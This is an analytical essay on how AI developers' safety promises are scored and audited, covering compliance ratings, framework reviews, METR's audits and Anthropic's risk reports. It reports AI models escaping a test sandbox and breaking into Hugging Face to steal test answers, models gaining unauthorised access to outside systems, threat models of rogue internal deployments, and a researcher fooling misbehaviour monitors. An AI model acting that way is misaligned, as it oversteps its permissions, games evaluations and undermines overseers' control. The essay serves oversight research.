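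The search should be equally thorough for every company. Wang and colleagues collected each company's main documents by hand, then asked an AI search service the same question about every indicator and read the sources it found. They accepted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

Two of the researchers then separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because about half of the final scores were ones, so two people guessing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about half the time. The scorers of the Foundation Model Transparency Index agreed far more often. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, which careful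 scoring can't fully make up for.

Companies should also have a chance to correct mistakes before publication, as they did in the transparency index. The assessor should keep a dated copy of every promise, because companies revise them.

### Evidence that companies acted

Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies an average of 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

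These scores measure published evidence of action, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to tell the public anything. A zero may also mean that the commitment did not apply. The version that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company with weaker models could arguably sign it without having to do anything. Some of the other signatories hardly developed models.

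Companies could also earn points on indicators that didn't apply to them. Four indicators, worth 13 percentage points of the total score, concerned ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and companies that made neither passed all four automatically.

Protection of model weights scored worst, with an average of 17% in the paper's summary and 22.9% in its results. The figures differ because the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while the tables give it full marks. On either figure, companies disclosed little. Some silence is reasonable, since detailed descriptions of a company's defences could help a thief. But at least one company had documented each of the three measures, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk. A buyer who sees a zero should ask the company about it before assuming it broke its commitment.

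A high score does not show that the commitments changed the developer's behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to report this anyway.

### What the promises contain

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, their policies for identifying and limiting severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit, found that twelve companies had published one and six had not. In the March 2026 version, they scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

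Each criterion has a scale from 0% to 100%, and firm promises score higher than statements that a company "may" do something. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard that much older industries took decades to reach.

A company that adopted the best existing promise on every criterion would score 51%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their rivals. Some of the best examples come from companies that are not at the frontier. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, has a dedicated management committee for AI risk, and the chipmaker NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. However, no company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so there was no example to copy on that criterion.

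This method assesses only a company's published documents. A company can therefore get a high score for an excellent framework that it ignores, or a low score for a vague one despite having strong private safeguards. For instance, xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company at first released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42.

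### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert opinion. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

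Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest area was preparation for extreme risks from future AI, where no company scored above a D+.

| | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | Expert index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Published evidence that a company acted | The content of its written promises | Experts' opinion of its practices, documents and products |
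| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Items scored | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators without fixed weights |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

The index judges models as well as developers. Four indicators use results from benchmarks that test the companies' models, and others in the same area cover features such as watermarks. That area makes up a sixth of the overall grade. Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe, which reflects the company's policy views more than how carefully it works.

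Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. A panel with different concerns might grade differently, though this doesn't make the experts' grades wrong. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add whatever controls they need. The objection is fair for some safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework.

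The ratings also overlap. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, although its own experts chose the grades. Anthropic's first place in both is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the studies were independent.

### How weights change a ranking

Stelling and colleagues gave four areas equal weight. Someone who cared only about how a company handles particular risks might leave out the fourth, which covers the company's committees and reporting lines.

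| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% |
| **Average of all four** | **34%** | **33%** |
| **Average without governance** | **29%** | **33%** |

OpenAI would then take first place without any change to its framework. It would lead whenever governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three areas shared the rest equally. Elsewhere, the paper gives OpenAI's governance score as 39% instead of 35%, and the two companies would tie with that figure, so a one-point lead is too small to justify choosing one supplier over the other.

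Weighting also changes the ranking in the White House study. Google leads Microsoft by 77% to 73% when all 30 indicators count equally. When the eight commitments count equally, Microsoft leads by about 74% to 72%, because its strong results on two commitments with few indicators carry more weight.

If the expert index left out the area that contains the benchmarks, xAI would score about the same as Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai, both of which it now trails. The top three would still be well ahead. Broad groupings like these are more reliable than exact positions. An assessor should choose the weights before seeing any scores, then try a few reasonable alternatives and report which conclusions stay the same.

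### When the promise itself changes

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. In February 2025, xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards. By August it said only that it might give outside testers and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by a number, such as twice the 2020 to 2024 rate of AI progress. The next version of its framework referred only to substantial acceleration compared with historical rates, which made it harder for outsiders to tell when a model had crossed the threshold. Neither company clearly justified the changes. Their private practices may have stayed the same or even improved, but outsiders could not tell.

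The most disputed changes concern pledges to pause development. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026, in the third version of its framework, and made any pause depend partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

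The argument for such conditions is that pausing alone may do little good if rivals carry on, and may hand the lead to a less careful company. Anthropic at least explained its change publicly and at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with unexplained edits elsewhere. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

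Critics reply that if each company's duty depends on its rivals' behaviour, all of them can lower their standards together. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also notes that the companies have not defined what would trigger or end a joint pause, or who would decide. Another reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accuses companies in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute of planning to release new systems even when that is demonstrably unsafe.

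The companies may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but a conditional pledge is much harder to check. An assessor would need to know what the company had done, how capable its rivals' models were, and how well the rivals protected them.

A company can also raise its compliance score by weakening its promises. Suppose it makes ten promises and keeps eight, for a score of 80%. If it deletes the two it broke, its score rises to 100% even though its behaviour has not changed. Assessors should therefore score the strength of the promises separately from compliance, and keep deleted promises on the record with the company's explanation.

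### Checking one promise: GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The case could become an early test of SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

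A compliance check starts with the text in force at the time. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" ability in a dangerous area until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. For cybersecurity, the required safeguards included protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use, in case a model skilled at hacking deceived its developers or sabotaged their work.

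The assessor then has to establish whether the model triggered the rule. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's system card was less certain, as described earlier, but the company accepted that the safeguards for that level applied, so the dispute was about which safeguards the level required.

In the card, OpenAI also described extensive measures against misuse by customers, including automated monitoring and identity checks for some users. To guard against misalignment when the model was used inside the company, it relied mainly on a system that reviewed the model's activity afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring did not work in real time, so it could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for a report on internal safeguards.

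OpenAI argued that it did not need to meet that standard yet. In a note in the card, it called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

The evidence for that was limited. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. Its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed that the model lacked the ability. But testers from a US government centre saw the model make progress on hard hacking problems over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The security firm Irregular, however, found that the model could not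 solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios.

OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as a safety policy, since a model that can hack but cannot carry out a long plan is less likely to succeed at sabotage. It is less convincing as a reading of the published promise. OpenAI conceded that the text could suggest that High hacking ability alone required the safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published long before the dispute, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, which suggests that at least one careful reader had understood the framework as the Midas Project did.

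An assessor should record that the safeguards fell short of the standard, that OpenAI disputes whether the standard applied, and that it published its interpretation only when it released the model. If the scoring system allows only yes or no, the evidence favours no. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same here makes sense because otherwise a company could benefit from writing unclear promises. A "no" would be a judgement about OpenAI's promise, not a legal finding or proof that the model had done any harm.

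### What happened next

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By late July no official finding had been reported, but the question of compliance had come up again after a serious incident.

That month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown security flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states, complaining that it had failed to confirm that the environment was secure and isolated.

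*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models had worked independently for days. This appears to meet even OpenAI's narrower condition for the safeguards, and the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were. The incident involved later models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy in February, but it does show that the missing safeguards were more than a technicality, because within five months OpenAI had models that needed them.

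The incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI should pause development. OpenAI had said in its framework that if a model reached the higher "Critical" level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Several safety experts thought the models had reached that level. But the definition of "Critical" referred to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the founder of the Midas Project acknowledged that the flaws used in the attack might not qualify. The unclear threshold again made it hard to judge whether OpenAI was complying with its framework.

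In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that another upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company paused some internal work on Astra. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began another revision of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). This is evidence in the company's favour, because pausing work is expensive. In July, OpenAI also described suspending internal access to a different long-running model after it behaved in unwanted ways, then restoring access with new tests and stronger safeguards.

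The promise covered both stopping work and what had to be ready before it restarted. Outsiders knew that OpenAI had stopped some work, but they still could not verify that the safeguards met the Critical standard before work on Astra resumed.

OpenAI then asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thinks such rules may be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. An assessor should give the request less weight than the pauses, because a developer gives up much less by asking for a rule than by stopping work.

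### Whether a good record predicts good conduct

None of the three ratings tests whether companies that keep their promises behave better later or build safer models. Wang and colleagues scored evidence up to a single date. Stelling and colleagues say better frameworks could substantially improve safety if framework quality correlates with lower risk, but they assume that link instead of measuring it. They also suggest that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

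OpenAI came first in the White House study, yet by mid-2026 it had faced the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the attack on Hugging Face. But one company's record cannot establish a pattern. Developers with the most capable models also have more opportunities for serious accidents, and a more secretive company might have had a similar accident without telling anyone.

A proper study would score companies at one date and compare the scores with later outcomes that were not used to calculate them, such as repeated tests of their models by outsiders. Such a study would be difficult because there are so few developers. With twelve companies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. The highest scorers also tend to be the largest and richest, so researchers would struggle to separate the effect of keeping promises from the effect of having money.

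Scores also change quickly. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the expert index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's fall may be partly because it did not answer the survey for the Summer 2026 edition, but a developer's rank in one edition still seems to be an uncertain guide to its rank in the next.

A narrower record is probably more useful to a buyer. If the hospital mainly worries that the developer will change the model without warning, it can ask the developer for a list of past changes and the notice customers received, then check a few of the dates with other customers. If the developer gave two weeks' notice for each of its last ten changes, the hospital has some reason to expect the same next time, but that record is not evidence that the new version will list every drug allergy.

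## Auditing a developer from the inside

Ratings built from public documents can cover only what a company chooses to publish. An auditor who can question staff, read internal records and test unreleased models can check whether engineers follow the safety framework and whether a published risk rating matches what the company privately believes. Few outsiders had such access before 2026. That year METR examined four large developers and then spent eleven weeks inside one of them, Anthropic. Its work gives some evidence of what an audit can find and how much of what it finds the company can keep from the public.

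### The course of an audit

An audit begins with an agreement about scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each kind, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is narrower, and suggests studying a developer's internal incidents, whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm, and how much AI speeds up the company's research. A hospital worried about patient privacy would learn almost nothing from favourable findings on all three.

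The auditor and the company then negotiate access, which may include the model's internal workings, training records, the allocation of computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. Companies have some reason to be nervous, because an auditor that works with several developers holds confidential information from all of them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole an access key for publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality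 agreement. This lowers the risk of a leak but leaves fewer people able to check the auditors' conclusions.

Auditors can interview employees to learn how they think the company works, then check the records to see whether they are right. Gathering the records can itself expose a fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, which found three incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set containing a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic might eventually have found the fourth incident without METR, but the prospect of an outside reader made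 it re-examine a search it had already reported to the public.

Auditors also need to test unreleased models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An audit limited to public products during that period would have missed it.

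Auditors can also test the safeguards around such models. One of METR's researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent (METR, 2026). With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors for severe misbehaviour. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they do to an AI agent's written reasoning. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable the monitors. Customers testing the public product could not have discovered the weakness or why it mattered less than it first appeared to.

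Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in auditors' draft findings without influencing the conclusions. This is harder when the company responds by rewriting the document under review. In early 2026, METR dealt with this by publishing two reviews. METR (2026) first reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version that it received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. It did the same in May with the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe was very low (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Readers who have both reviews can see which criticisms came first and what the company planned to change.

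At the end of the audit, Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Because its findings would expire, slow-moving matters such as governance would be examined thoroughly at intervals, a release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and automated checks would monitor what changes from day to day.

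### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much checking supports an audit's conclusion. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so they have an interest in how people grade this kind of work.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Whether it was feasible in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information that the company supplies; the conclusions mostly concern one system | Yes, as the best existing practice |
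| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states, because the auditor sees more private information and examines the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still less, but the auditor cannot yet exclude serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could conceal deception large enough to change the conclusion | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. They want companies, philanthropists and governments to pay for research that would make the two higher levels possible.

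The levels differ most in how well an auditor could detect dishonesty by the company. An AAL-1 auditor can notice that a test was badly designed, but would probably not notice that a model was missing from the company's list. An AAL-2 auditor can compare interviews with logs and board papers, which makes a lie harder to sustain. The lie could still succeed if enough people cooperated, as Volkswagen's employees did when they hid the cheating software from regulators for years. To rule out a secret model, an auditor would presumably have to account for what all the company's computers were doing.

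AAL-2 may be enough for most purposes, because a developer that wants to know whether its safeguards work has no motive to deceive the auditor about them. The higher levels matter more when a company would gain a great deal by cheating, for example under an agreement among rivals to pause.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the clearest example so far of an audit aimed at companies instead of releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its research was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public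 report about the industry.

METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start what it calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means referred to the agents' abilities, motive to any tendency to attempt something harmful, and opportunity to whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

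Answering this required assessing both the model and the company's governance. Two companies could run identical weights and face different risks if one monitored its agents more closely, but weak monitoring matters little if the agents cannot exploit it.

METR concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

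METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, at any point before approving the use of its private information. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether any others started. If companies were more likely to withdraw after a bad private report, the published account of the industry would be too favourable.

The companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits after their comments.

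METR's good relations with the companies also affected the report. METR offered the silent exit partly to protect those relations, and it did not push back on every redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on ability or safety, so the report is nearly useless to a buyer choosing between two of them.

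These pressures probably made the report milder. They therefore give little reason to doubt its main finding, which is unwelcome to all four companies, but more reason to suspect that some details were worse than the public version suggests. The exercise seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues. METR examined whole companies and used private information, but it still had to believe much of what the companies told it.

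### Two reviews of one risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on its models from February to July that rated the risk from misalignment as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at low, but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. It also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

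METR reviewed two parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on the internal version of the document and described their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

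Anthropic and METR therefore both rated the risk as low, but for different reasons, which affects whether the rating will hold for later models. If good monitoring kept the risk low, the next model might be safe too, but if the reason was the model's limited ability, the argument weakens with each more capable model.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut parts of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

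The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covered automated research. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches that threshold when its overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

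Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

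The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it omitted how small the margin was and that the company thought it might have crossed the threshold. Discovering this required someone who was allowed to read both versions, because neither testing a released model nor scoring the company on its published documents would have revealed it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day as the second review, METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tried to measure how fast the company's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and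 studied test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that its staff read employee surveys and saw results for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied on an index that combines scores from many tests, and it varied with how METR analysed the scores.

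| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If the figure were 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers: Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, or Anthropic might tune its models less closely to such tests than its rivals do.

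METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The data can't confirm or rule this out, because a factor of two is well within their uncertainty. But the threshold also counts a doubling that the company only expects, which makes Cotra's view more plausible. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

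Outsiders can check METR's reasoning only to a limited extent. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is sensible, since a full account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help others do the same. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where checking would be most useful. METR did what it could by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

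News reports left out most of this caution. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a fair headline but omits the range.

### Who controls publication

METR's terms improved over the year. In mid-October it set out its approach to transparency. A company may redact private information, but METR may tell readers that material was redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

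| Assessment | What METR could use | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and answers to questions | Leave silently or redact, but not block the final report |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal Risk Report only | Block or redact the review |
| Research review and assessment, 5 November | The private Risk Report, internal data and interviews | Redact, while METR could disclose that it had |

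The misalignment review came out after the new approach began, but it used older terms because METR had agreed to write it earlier. Each document has a short statement about its terms at the top. Without these statements, a reader could easily assume that METR had the same freedom in all of the documents.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun a closer arrangement, giving a METR team access like that of an employee. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models and own no shares in the company they assess.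 It also cited an accord with the White House in which companies had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot take away. This seems right, since Anthropic could stop inviting METR after an unpleasant report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Doing so would be embarrassing after such a public announcement, which gives METR some protection, but much less than a banking law would.

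### Auditors on the payroll

A company can also audit itself through an internal audit function, a team of employees who examine the rest of the company. If set up properly, the team answers to the board and not to the managers whose work it checks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues have proposed internal audit functions for frontier developers.

Internal auditors would have several advantages over METR. They could read documents without negotiating for access or facing redactions, follow a model from the start of training, and raise a problem the day they found it. The company would also worry less about leaks. But internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, may be friends with the people they examine, and usually cannot tell the public what they find.

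The closest comparison so far comes from Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's summer 2025 models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the report, as did METR, and Anthropic published both reviews. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public version left out.

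This review involved two colleagues reading one report rather than an audit department, and a single case cannot show whether inside or outside reviewers find more. But Hubinger had led the research on hidden triggers in *Sleeper Agents*, and an outside auditor would struggle to hire many people with that background. Anthropic's August report also included a review by Claude, which is even less independent than an employee.

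The two kinds of audit complement each other. Internal auditors could check safeguards continuously, and an outside auditor could repeat a sample of their work to see how reliable it is, as financial auditors often do. The transcripts that Anthropic missed are a reason to include the outside check. The company seems to have searched in good faith but with a method that skipped some of the material, and nobody realised until it had to prepare the transcripts for someone else.

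### Paying for independence

The obvious source of funding for outside auditors is the company they examine. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it would have a reason to want reassuring results even if somebody else paid for the evaluation.

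METR avoids the first problem by refusing payment, but it still depends on companies for access and free use of their models. A reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR has also acknowledged, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic if it had to meet the rules for accountants.

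METR's published work is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Twice in 2026 it wrote that Anthropic had not properly supported its claims about risk. But outsiders can see only the criticisms that METR published, and METR has admitted leaving out a few.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also require people who move between auditors and developers to wait before doing related work, and they want experiments with other ways of paying auditors.

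There is good evidence for changing how auditors are paid, though it comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-check some of their measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

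The factories got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of payment. It is also much easier to measure a chimney's emissions again than to repeat a judgement about misalignment. Still, random assignment and a common fund would be practical even with a handful of developers, if there were enough auditors to choose from.

### Checklists, old findings and too few auditors

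An audit can be reduced to completing a checklist. A checklist might have recorded that Anthropic had published a Risk Report in August that covered misalignment and gave a rating. It would have had no place for METR's criticism that the rating depended more on the models' limited ability than on the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and to change the scope when they find something unexpected. METR's reviews suggest that this approach finds faults a checklist would miss. However, two competent auditors might disagree, and a company can dismiss an opinion more easily than a failed requirement.

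A partial solution is to standardise the terms of the audit while leaving its substance to the auditors. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Readers could then check the auditor against this standard, even though the auditor did not use a checklist to assess the company.

Findings also go out of date. METR's second review covered models that existed on 15 July, and METR published it 16 weeks later, on 5 November, four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. By the estimate mentioned earlier, a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so the review took about as long as the usual gap between major models. The findings about how Anthropic writes its public reports should stay accurate for longer than those about its July models.

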